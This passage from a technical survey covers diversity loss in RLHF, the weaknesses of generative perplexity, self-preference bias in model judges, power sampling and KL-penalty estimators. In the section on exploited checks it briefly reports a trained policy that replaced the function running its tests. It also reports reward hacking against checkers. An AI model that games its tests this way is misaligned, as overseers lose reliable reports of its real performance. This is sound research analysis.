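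They propose matching the raters' split by replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1. The optimal policy then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), which reproduces the 51 to 49 split and does not depend on the reference model. But without a reference model, nonsense can also receive some of the probability, since a reward model seldom gives it an extremely low score. The practical version therefore covers only responses that resemble natural language.

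In experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the method reduced the divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences by 29 and 41 percent. The method is designed to reduce this divergence, so the result shows that training worked as intended but doesn't show that people preferred the output.

Preference collapse and typicality bias can reinforce each other. When two jokes are equally good, typicality bias can lead most raters to choose the more familiar one, and training with a weak penalty then magnifies the difference. Correcting the ratings would remove this artificial majority, but responses preferred by a real minority would still get too little probability. Xiao and colleagues correct the objective instead, but a model trained that way would still reproduce any bias in the ratings.

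### Recurring names in fiction

Repetition across many texts is easy to see in characters' names. Zhang and colleagues asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye," and all three stories they print from direct prompting begin with a woman named Elara vanishing. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about a friend's email, the last star in the universe and a DJ who collapses at work.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied character names in 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters drawn at random from a model's stories had the same first name 7.3 percent of the time on average. Turning on a model's reasoning mode made no difference.

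Banning the most common names led the models to overuse other names instead, and the share of names that appear in civil registries fell by more than half. Jang and colleagues found a similar shift with numbers. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78 percent of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52 percent.

A method based on verbalized sampling worked much better. It has four steps.

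1. The model writes a story with placeholders instead of names.
2. It proposes five sets of names, with a probability for each set.
3. A program lowers the chance of choosing any set whose names the model has used often, in earlier stories or in the current batch.
4. The program picks a set, fills in the names and updates its count.

The first two steps cut repetition by 89 percent when selection used only the model's stated probabilities. Adding a count of earlier names raised the reduction to 95 percent and lowered the chance of a shared name to 0.4 percent. A single request cannot include this count, because the model does not know which names it used in other conversations.

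Typicality bias is a poor explanation for these particular names. Elara is far more common in models' fiction than in people's, so familiarity from ordinary reading is unlikely to make raters favour it. It might still be a base model's most likely single name for a certain kind of story, and sharpening would then make it dominant. But in at least one case there is direct evidence for a simpler source. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced a recurring pattern of lighthouses and characters named Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

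### Models that are too varied

Trained models are not always less varied than people. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, divided the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means that the model is less varied than people. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four instruction-tuned models they tested had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they measured how similar the programs' structure was, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than human programmers did.

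Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. A theorem in the same paper explains why this should happen. If p is the distribution of human answers and q the model's, the two chances of coincidence differ by at most

√KL(p ‖ q).

Supervised fine-tuning reduces this divergence, which averages over the human answers rather than the model's. Suppose two people give the same answer to a survey question 20 percent of the time. If fine-tuning reduces the divergence to 0.01 nats, two of the model's answers must match between 10 and 30 percent of the time. This bound is useful for short answers but not for stories, where the divergence is usually above 1 nat and the bound allows any match rate.

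Supervised fine-tuning thus moves the variety of a model's output towards that of its examples, whether that means more variety or less. This fits the Olmo results, in which the largest loss of variety came from imitating two other models. The remedy for a narrow fine-tuned model is then a large enough set of more varied examples.

More ratings would not remove typicality bias, because the reward model would only learn the bias more accurately. As Skobelev and colleagues note, even a reward model that estimates raters' preferences perfectly can preserve their bias towards conventional responses. The prompting experiment did not measure how much this bias reduces variety. Measuring that would require training two policies that differ only in whether the reward has been corrected for typicality, and Zhang and colleagues leave correcting reward models to future work.

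## Reference likelihood as a score for text quality

The KL penalty combines the likelihood of a policy's text under the reference model with the policy's entropy. When researchers use likelihood to score finished text, they usually leave out the entropy. The most common such score is *generative perplexity*, the perplexity of a model's own samples under a separate, fixed scoring model. People easily confuse it with *validation perplexity*, an older measure in which the model under test scores text that people wrote.

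### Two measures with similar names

Let p be the distribution of human text, π the model under test and ρ the fixed scorer. Validation perplexity depends on the average of −log π(y) over human text. Since −log π(y) equals −log p(y) plus log( p(y)/π(y) ), this average splits into two terms, and generative perplexity splits in the same way:

validation: E_p[−log π(y)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ π)

generative: E_π[−log ρ(y)] = H(π) + KL(π ‖ ρ).

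Each perplexity is the exponential of its line divided by the number of tokens.

The entropy of human text, H(p), is the same for every model tested on the same text, so a model with lower validation perplexity fits the data better. Generative perplexity depends instead on the entropy of the model under test, so a model can lower it either by moving closer to the scorer or by becoming less varied. The score does not distinguish the two.

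The earlier example of four responses shows the difference. Suppose people give these responses with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the scorer has learned those probabilities perfectly, and each response is one token long.

| Model under test | Validation perplexity | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first response | infinite | 2.0 |
| Same probabilities as people | 3.1 | 3.1 |
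| Each response a quarter of the time | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Always the fourth response | infinite | 20.0 |

Validation perplexity is lowest for the model that matches people. Generative perplexity measures likelihood but doesn't reward variety, so it is lowest for the model that always repeats the scorer's most probable response. Repeating that response only part of the time also lowers the score. A model that does so half the time and matches people otherwise scores 2.5.

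Researchers use generative perplexity mainly for diffusion language models. Most language models write one token after another, so the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities. A diffusion model starts from a sequence of masks or noise and repeatedly revises many positions at once. It can reach the same text by an enormous number of routes, and the probability of the text is a sum over all of them, which is infeasible to compute in practice. Researchers therefore draw samples from the diffusion model and score them with an ordinary language model, typically GPT-2 Large.

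### Good scores without a trained model

In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) tested how misleading this score can be. They built four text generators that need only counts of words and phrases in a body of text, with no training or access to the scorer.

- *Top-k* draws every token at random from the k most common ones.
- *Mirror* draws the first half of a text in the same way and then copies it as the second half.
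- *Periodic* lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency and repeats the list until the text is long enough.
- *Phrase bank* strings together common five-token phrases at random.

Franca and Tong compared these with trained models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, using 1,024 samples of up to 1,024 tokens from each source. The table shows some of the results. Word entropy measures the variety of tokens within a sample. Self-BLEU measures the overlap between samples and is 1 when they are identical. MAUVE compares whole collections of texts and is 1 when they match.

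| Source | Generative perplexity | Word entropy | Self-BLEU | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 | 0.307 |
| Periodic, k = 400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Plaid (diffusion) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 |
| Ordinary next-token model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.047 | 0.925 |
| Mirror, k = 5,000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 |
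| Phrase bank, m = 5,000 | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.276 | 0.010 |
| Top-k, k = 64 | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.144 | 0.004 |
| MDLM (diffusion) | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.044 | 0.827 |

Periodic's text begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to", "of" and "and". The text scored better than that of Plaid, a diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters. On a second collection, LM1B, a 64-token version scored 29.4, while human text scored 56.9.

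The likely reason is the one behind GPT-2's repetition loops. Once the list starts again, the scorer can predict every token. If it predicted the repeats with certainty, the perplexity over 1,024 tokens could be 19.6 even if each of the first 400 tokens had a probability of only about 1 in 2,000. Shorter lists, which repeat more often, had even lower perplexity. Several scored between 4.7 and 7.1 on OpenWebText, far below human text, with word entropy in the same range as the trained models' output.

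### Variety within a sample and between samples

Repetitive text can have a low generative perplexity, so researchers usually report word entropy beside it. Word entropy catches a model that writes "the the the", but not one that writes the same varied text every time. Periodic, for example, had the highest word entropy in the comparison, although it can produce only one text.

Subtracting H(π) from the cross-entropy would leave KL(π ‖ ρ), but a thousand samples give almost no information about the entropy of long texts. If all 1,024 samples are different, the simplest estimate is log 1,024, or 6.9 nats, whether the model can write a million texts or vastly more.

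Even with a perfect correction, the score would barely penalize a model for missing whole kinds of text. This direction of the divergence carries a small penalty, though Franca and Tong write that it carries none. A model that reproduces half of the scorer's distribution and drops the rest has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Spread over 1,024 tokens, this raises the perplexity by only 0.07 percent. The same model would have infinite validation perplexity because it assigns zero probability to some human text.

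A more practical check is *position-wise entropy*, which measures how much the token at each position varies between samples. Periodic scores zero, but Mirror passes because each position on its own looks as random as in Top-k. When Franca and Tong divided generative perplexity by the exponential of position-wise entropy, Mirror did better than every trained diffusion model.

### Comparing whole collections

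MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human-written ones. In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) describe how it works.

1. A fixed model, usually GPT-2 Large, turns each text into a list of numbers, its internal state after the last token.
2. A clustering program sorts all the texts, human and generated, into groups with similar numbers.
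3. The share of each collection in each group gives two histograms.
4. The program mixes the two histograms in varying proportions and computes the KL divergence of each from the mixture. The area under the resulting curve gives the score.

Suppose human texts fall equally into two groups and a model writes only texts from the first. An even mixture of the human and model distributions has shares of 0.75 in the first group and 0.25 in the second. The model's divergence from this mixture is 0.29 nats and the human collection's is 0.14, so the missing group lowers the score even if every generated text is excellent. Using the mixture keeps both divergences finite when one histogram has an empty group.

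MAUVE has weaknesses too. Kornhardt and colleagues found that its value depended on the number of samples and groups, and had not settled even with 5,000 samples. It also did not change when they replaced tokens near the beginning of the texts, because it uses the state after the last token.

Their alternative, SOL, keeps the fixed model's internal state at every token, so each text becomes a cloud of points. The program projects the cloud onto a random line, sorts the positions, and combines them with random weights into a single number. It does this for every text in both collections, sorts the two lists of numbers, and measures the gap between numbers of equal rank. The score averages this gap over many random lines and weightings. It is zero only if the two collections are the same, provided the model never gives two different texts the same internal state.

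In one test, Kornhardt and colleagues took 3,000 passages of human text and gradually replaced them with copies of a single passage. Word entropy stayed at 5.44. Generative perplexity fell from 14.1 to 8.9, an apparent improvement, while SOL rose sharply. The final 8.9 is the perplexity of the copied passage, so copying a passage with a perplexity above 14.1 would have made the score worse. The score depends on which passage is copied and does not measure the loss of the other 2,999.

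They also compared both measures with human rankings of eight combinations of GPT-2 model and decoding method. When both measures used the same GPT-2 states, the rank correlation with judgments of how human-like the text was came to 0.881 for SOL and 0.857 for MAUVE, the smallest difference possible with eight items. Using internal states from Dream, a newer model, made more difference and raised SOL's correlation to 0.952.

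These comparisons change the order of models considerably. Franca and Tong ranked the generators on six measures of whole collections, including MAUVE, and averaged the ranks. CoBit-M had the lowest generative perplexity of the twelve trained models but the worst average rank. MDLM had the highest perplexity but came fourth, and the ordinary next-token model came first.

CoBit-M also shows the danger of tuning a model by this score. With more sampling steps, its generative perplexity fell below that of human text, but its samples became more alike and moved further from the collection of human texts. ELF-B, another diffusion model, also moved away from human text, but by repeating words within a sample.

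The models' ranking depended on the measure, and four different models each came first on at least one of the six. The choice of internal representation affected the ranking more than the choice of formula did. Changing the representation moved one model from second place to ninth.

### A scorer's preference for its own text

Generative perplexity also depends on which model does the scoring. Kornhardt and colleagues had GPT-2 Large score text by all four sizes of GPT-2.

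| Model | Generative perplexity under GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|
| Small | 12.5 |
| Medium | 11.4 |
| Large | 7.5 |
| XL | 8.5 |

Large, the scorer, gave its own text a better score than text from the stronger XL. By the formula above, XL's text must have been more varied than Large's, further from Large's distribution, or both. Neither difference would make the text worse. SOL ranked the four model sizes in the expected order.

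Text from a more repetitive model can score higher than the scorer's own samples. But the score doesn't reliably show when a generator is better than the scorer, because it doesn't include any comparison with human writing.

### What readers thought of predictable stories

These failures concern collections of text, so likelihood might still be a fair guide to the quality of a single piece. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) tested this on fiction in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. They took 100 human stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 stories each. They had 115 volunteers rate stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who had written them. They also computed each story's perplexity under the base model Llama-3-8B.

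Perplexity had weak negative correlations with almost all of the ratings, meaning that readers slightly preferred the more predictable stories. The strongest correlations were −0.23 for effectiveness, which measured how well the story satisfied its prompt and entertained the reader, and −0.21 for elaboration. A correlation of −0.23 accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in ranks, so perplexity is little help in predicting how readers will rate a particular story.

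The result is evidence against treating surprise as quality, even though the most probable text can be dull. A token may be improbable because the writer chose a fresh image or because the sentence is clumsy. A plot twist can also be written in ordinary words, which would keep the perplexity low.

The correlation came mostly from the human stories. Among the machine stories, perplexity was almost unrelated to readers' ratings. Amateur fiction varies in polish as well as originality, and some of the improbable wording on Reddit is probably bad writing. This may explain why Sui's small correlations had the opposite sign, since they were for more skilled authors and a reward model trained on expert preferences.

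Each story also had only 2.2 ratings on average. Of the volunteers, 91 percent were native Italian speakers, and they could read the stories in translation, which may have smoothed over some of the odd wording. A rank correlation would also miss a peak in quality in the middle of the likelihood range, where the expected information hypothesis places the best text.

### Model judges and familiar text

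Many researchers now have a language model judge the quality of a text. This method doesn't define quality as probability, but the text's likelihood may still affect the model's judgment.

Tutone and colleagues also had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rate their stories. The human raters found little difference between human and machine stories, with average creativity scores of 3.16 and 3.27. Llama gave every machine story the full 5 points for creativity and scored the machine stories significantly higher than the human ones on all eleven qualities. Its scores also tended to be lower for stories with less predictable wording, measured by perplexity under the same model, and this was clearest for novelty and originality.

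Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that familiarity explains why judges favour their own answers. They used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people chose between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other model's. In one example, GPT-4 was asked to list blue items and first explained that it could not see physical objects. People preferred GPT-3.5's plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

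To test the explanation, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity under the judge. Most of the six open models they tested chose the lower-perplexity answer more often, and four favored it more strongly than people did. They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, most judges chose the lower-perplexity answer about equally often in both groups.

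There is good evidence that familiarity contributes to the bias, but it doesn't show that familiarity is the only cause. Perplexities were not available for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias. Another judge, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured low-perplexity text more strongly than people did, and its own answers had lower perplexity for it than others' answers, yet it rated its own answers slightly too low.

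In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from judges in four model families, which compared answers by members of all four but never scored their own output. Answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from judges of their own family than from other judges. Judges also found answers from their own family easier to predict, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for other families' answers. Adding likelihood to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61 percent, but the remaining effect was still significant.

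That figure does not measure the share caused by familiarity, because something else, such as a shared idea of what a good answer contains, could make a family's text both more predictable and more appealing to its judges. Awuni and colleagues note that a proper test would change how predictable an answer is while holding its quality fixed.

### Familiarity and self-recognition

A judge might also favour its own text because it recognizes the text as its own. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, report that self-preference is related to how well a judge can identify its own output. They also show that quality can't explain all of the preference. They asked judges whether answers met criteria that a program could check, such as containing no commas. Among answers that failed, some judges were more than 50 percent more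 likely to pass their own than those of unrelated models.

Recognition and familiarity are hard to separate in ordinary text, because the features that identify a model's style also make the text predictable to it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in style by having ten models each select sets of story constraints from a shared list and then judge the sets. The models still made different choices, but all the sets used the same wording. Without labels, the models' preference for their own choices disappeared. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

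A judge's belief about who wrote a text can therefore bias the judge even when the wording is the same. But hiding names is not necessarily an effective remedy. *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a 2026 paper on medical answers, reports that revealing the models' names reduced self-preference by about 8 percent. Those judges read full answers, so they could see the wording with or without names.

Other results also suggest that familiarity plays a limited role in judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity. At equal perplexity, the judge still favoured English answers over Chinese ones. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), the judge chose stories by reasoning models in 59 of 60 pairs, whereas people chose them 55.2 percent of the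 time. Those stories had a higher perplexity under one of the judge models, so familiarity explains this preference poorly.

The bias matters most when a model judge supplies the training reward. A judge that scores familiar text higher adds a likelihood term to the reward, as human typicality bias does, but this term measures likelihood under the judge. Combining judges from several model families weakens the effect. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

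Judges that read one text at a time also share a flaw with generative perplexity, since a model scores highest by always producing the text they rate highest. Three of the four model judges that Franca and Tong used correctly ranked all four untrained generators below every trained model. But one of the three, Nemotron, ranked CoBit-M third among the trained models, even though CoBit-M's samples were very similar to one another.

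### Where likelihood is still useful

Likelihood can help detect garbled text, such as the string of invented names in Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues' experiment. It works better for flagging individual texts than for ranking models, since random draws from 64 common tokens scored slightly better on average than the trained model MDLM. Scoring a text in short stretches should also help. Periodic's average looks normal because the predictable repeats offset the first 400 tokens, which would stand out if scored separately.

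Likelihood is most reliable for comparing models on fixed human text. For instance, *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (Zekri, Uscidda and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on OpenWebText by their perplexity on other collections, including LM1B and Wikitext. A model can't improve this score by writing duller text, because it writes nothing during the test. The comparison is fair only if the models tokenize text the same way.

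For diffusion models, the reported perplexity is usually an upper bound on the true value. Kornhardt and colleagues warn that this bound is tighter for some kinds of diffusion model than for others, so a lower reported perplexity may reflect a tighter bound rather than a better model. Validation perplexity also measures how well a model fits the data, not how useful it is, and fit and usefulness diverged when Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned their reference model.

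Likelihood can also be one measure among several. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) combines an automatic score built from perplexity, diversity and coherence with two sets of human ratings, without choosing weights for the three. One source of text beats another only if it does at least as well under every scale consistent with the measurements, and any source that no other clearly beats stays on a shortlist. Human writing stayed on the shortlist when it was compared with five decoding methods for the model Qwen 2.5-7B. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues estimate that only 7.6 percent of papers on text generation in 2024 evaluated several criteria jointly, while 88 percent reported their measures one by one.

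Franca and Tong would replace generative perplexity with a model judge whose judgments agree with people's, and report it alongside word entropy, position-wise entropy and several comparisons of whole collections. They also propose a simple check that any new measure ranks the untrained generators last.

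## Tasks with checkable answers

A correct solution to an equation is no worse for being predictable. When answers are either right or wrong, the usefulness of favoring probable text depends on whether that text is more often correct. It often is, but common mistakes can also be probable.

### Sampling from a sharpened base model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raised models' accuracy without any training or reward by favouring responses to which the models already assigned high probability. They sampled from the *power distribution*, which gives each response y a probability proportional to ρ(y)⁴, where ρ is the model's ordinary distribution. The exponent sharpens the distribution over whole responses, as a low weight on entropy does in Slocum and colleagues' formula.

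Lowering the temperature sharpens each token choice separately, while the power distribution sharpens the probabilities of complete solutions, and the results differ. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. The first opening leads to one solution with probability 0.4, and the second leads to three with probability 0.2 each. A temperature of 1/2 squares the openings' probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, so the second opening is chosen 69 percent of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the complete solutions instead gives the first opening a 57 percent chance. The power distribution thus favours an opening that leads to one likely solution over an opening that leads to several less likely ones.

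Sampling from this distribution directly would require summing over all possible texts. Karan and Du approximate the sampling with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two probabilities.

1. The model extends the text by a block of 192 tokens, at a low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program keeps the new version or returns to the old one. The chance of keeping it depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, raised to the fourth power and corrected for how readily the model proposes each version.
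4. After ten such rewrites, the program moves on to the next block.

If the model proposed rewrites at the ordinary temperature, a rewrite half as probable as the current version would replace it one time in eight. No step checks the answer. To produce a response of 679 tokens, the average on one mathematics test, the model must generate about nine times that many.

The table compares accuracy, in percent, with that of models trained by GRPO on mathematics problems.

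| Model and task | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, mathematics | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
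| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, programming | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the Qwen models, power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming, which GRPO had not trained on. Its largest lead over GRPO, on programming with Phi, is weak evidence for power sampling because that GRPO run ended up scoring below its starting model. A low temperature alone achieved more than 60 percent of the gain on mathematics for all three models.

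*Pass@1* is the accuracy of a single attempt, averaged over problems. *Pass@k* also reflects useful variety, because it is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves, and repeating the same wrong answer doesn't raise it. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling had a higher pass@k than GRPO for every k above 1 and matched the base model at the largest k. GRPO's responses were also more concentrated than power sampling's at the highest likelihoods under the base model.

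Later work has reduced the computation required. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, report that the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few uncertain decision points, and they concentrate the rewriting there. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed.

Power sampling helps less on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on three base models with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. On the 500 mathematics problems Karan and Du had used, it scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than sampling at a temperature of 0.6, at most 27 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning. With eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B solved 400 problems using power sampling and 408 using ordinary sampling. Power sampling brought no consistent gain on AIME, a harder mathematics competition,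 where favouring probable text in long responses brought back the loops known from degeneration and raised the share of responses that ended in repetition from 6.7 to 13.1 percent.

### When probable answers are right

Sharpening assumes that more probable continuations of a prompt tend to be correct more often. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title, states this assumption openly. It is plausible when there are many different ways to go wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.4 and each of six wrong ones 0.1. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the correct solution a probability of 0.98.

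If the seven texts were equally good stories, the same exponent would give the first one 98 percent of the probability and improve nothing. A reader who asked for several stories would keep getting the same one. Whether sharpening helps or harms therefore depends on whether it removes errors or good alternatives.

Sharpening lowers accuracy when the most likely solution is wrong. If a wrong solution has a probability of 0.5, the correct one 0.3 and two others 0.1 each, sharpening cuts the chance of a correct answer from 30 to 11 percent. Accuracy can also fall when the model gives the right answer the higher total probability, because the exponent applies to the probability of each text rather than each answer. Suppose six derivations with a probability of 0.1 each lead to the right answer, and one with a probability of 0.4 leads to a wrong answer. Ordinary samples are right 60 percent of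 the time, so a majority vote would usually succeed, but sharpened samples are right only 2 percent of the time.

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers can correct a common error if the policy sometimes produces the right answer. GRPO samples a group of responses to each problem and rewards those that score above the group's average. If a correct answer comes up once in 100 samples, 85 percent of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, and the policy learns nothing from them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) concludes that training on verifiable rewards helps when the model's most frequent answer is right, but can erase a correct answer that is rarer.

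### Why many recipes drop the KL penalty

*DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, established the practice of leaving out the penalty. *DAPO* argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a policy learning to write long chains of reasoning moves far from the initial model anyway. It also replaces the reward model, which a policy could exploit, with a rule that gives 1 for a final answer equivalent to the known one and −1 otherwise.

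The first reason is stronger for long responses. If a policy differs from the reference by 0.05 nats per token, the total over 6,500 tokens is 325 nats. With a reward of 1 point for a correct answer, a KL penalty with β = 0.05 would subtract about 16 points, far more than the reward. Even β = 0.001 would subtract about a third of a point. Most of this divergence would come from changes in how the model reasons, because answering correctly requires little divergence when the reference already solves the problem occasionally.

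DAPO reached 50 percent on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 30 percent for plain GRPO. The paper attributes the gain to five other changes and does not measure the effect of dropping the penalty. One of these changes counters a fall in entropy by raising the limit on how much a token's probability can grow in each update, from the usual 20 percent to 28 percent. Under the usual limit, a token at 0.01 can reach only 0.012, while one at 0.9 can approach 1. The higher limit kept the output more varied.

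*UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the KL penalty. Lambert lists recent agent-training recipes that also remove it, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. He adds that such recipes now mainly limit drift from the model that generated the training samples, which can lag behind the model being updated. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), however, describes a large open model whose training kept a KL term.

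### Exploited checks, unstable runs and lost skills

A policy can exploit a checker too. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, a policy replaced the function that ran its tests. Mathematical answers are easier to check, but the same answer can be written in many ways, and DAPO rewrote its problems to have integer answers because parsing formulas introduced mistakes. Checking only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses and faulty derivations that reach the right result.

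In *SAGE*, Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with and without the KL penalty. Removing the penalty raised the training reward substantially, but average pass@1 on test problems fell from 26.6 to 25.8 percent and pass@256 from 71.4 to 70.1 percent. They call this reward hacking, but they identify no flaw in the checker that the policy exploited, and ordinary overfitting to the training problems would look the same. The drops in test scores are also small compared with the variation between runs.

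The evidence on stability is clearer. Large training runs are often *asynchronous*, meaning that some machines generate responses while others update the policy, so the responses come from an outdated version. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct asynchronously on arithmetic puzzles. Runs without a penalty became unstable, but runs with a penalty at only β = 0.005 remained stable when it was implemented in one of two suitable ways. The researchers note that regularly resetting the reference can close the remaining performance gap.

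A policy trained on one kind of task can also lose other skills. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task (R² = 0.96). They averaged this divergence over the original model's outputs, whereas the usual KL penalty averages over the trained model's. Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning tended to find solutions closer to the original model than supervised fine-tuning did, so some restraint remains when the penalty is left out.

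### How the estimator changes the penalty

Whether a penalty helps also depends on how the program computes it. Programs estimate the KL divergence from the tokens that the policy samples, and they can do so in several ways. With π for the policy's probability of a token and ρ for the reference's, the two most common estimators are

K1 = log(π/ρ)

K3 = ρ/π − 1 − log(ρ/π).

In the earlier example, the policy gave a plain answer half the time and a vivid answer the other half. K1 is −0.59 for the plain answer and 1.61 for the vivid one, while K3 is 0.21 and 0.81. Both average 0.51, the true divergence, but K3 is never negative and varies less, which is why many programs use it. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), InstructGPT's training used K1, and DeepSeekMath, the project that introduced GRPO, used K3.

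Shah and colleagues show that an estimate can be correct on average and still have the wrong effect on training. A program can subtract the estimate from the reward, which changes how strongly training reinforces each sampled text. Or it can put the estimate directly into the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and differentiate the formula while treating the sampled text as fixed. The second method ignores that changing the policy also changes which texts it samples. Each of the four combinations affects the policy differently.

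| Estimator and position | Average pressure on the policy | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Lowers the usual KL divergence | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | None | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Lowers the usual KL but raises the forward KL | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Lowers the forward KL at each token | Stable |

Including K1 in the loss has no effect on average because the policy's probabilities always sum to 1. Its gradient lowers the probability of each sampled token, but these changes cancel out when averaged over all possible tokens, so K1 only adds noise.

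Using K3 in the reward fails because it penalizes tokens that the policy already uses too little. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.01. K1 is −3.9, so subtracting it raises the reward and makes the token more likely. K3 is 45, so subtracting it lowers the reward, which makes the token even rarer and moves the policy further from the reference.

GRPO popularized putting the K3 estimator in the loss. On contexts written by the policy, the gradient of this term is, on average, the gradient of the forward KL, which averages over the reference model's token probabilities. Many experiments described as using the usual KL penalty may therefore have used a different one.

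Shah and colleagues compared the two stable versions by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss for both models. The average relative improvement on mathematics was 6 percent for Qwen and 16 percent for Llama. On college science questions, which were outside the training task, it was 19 percent for Qwen and 4 percent for Llama. A larger β lowered accuracy with either version, so the penalty can hurt performance even when it is computed correctly.

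A third estimator, K2, is half the square of K1. *KDRL* (2025) points out that K2 has the wrong average but the right derivative in the loss, the reverse of K3. In the example above, K2 averages 0.73 instead of 0.51. It is therefore a sound way to penalize the divergence, though poor for reporting it.

These results hold when the sampled text comes from the current policy. In asynchronous training, an older policy may have written the text, and none of the four combinations gives the exact derivative. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrects K3 by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one. The paper reports that the original K3 goes wrong most when the policy gives a token a much lower probability than the reference does.

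### Training that keeps the reference's solutions

Training can raise average pass@1 while making the model much less likely to solve some problems. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50 percent of attempts and another in 2 percent. After training, the rates are 90 percent and 0.1 percent. Average pass@1 rises from 26 to 45 percent, but average pass@64 falls from 86 to 53 percent, because the trained model rarely solves the second problem even in 64 attempts.

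Li and colleagues observe this pattern and attribute it to using either the usual KL penalty or none. The usual KL divergence barely penalizes a policy for dropping a solution, so they use two divergences that average at least partly over the reference's outputs. These are the forward KL and the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each distribution with an even mixture of the two.

1. The initial model answers each training question eight times. Questions that it nearly always answers correctly go into one set, and the rest go into another.
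2. On the harder questions, the policy trains on the reward alone, with no penalty.
3. On the questions already mastered, the policy trains to stay close to correct answers saved from the initial model.

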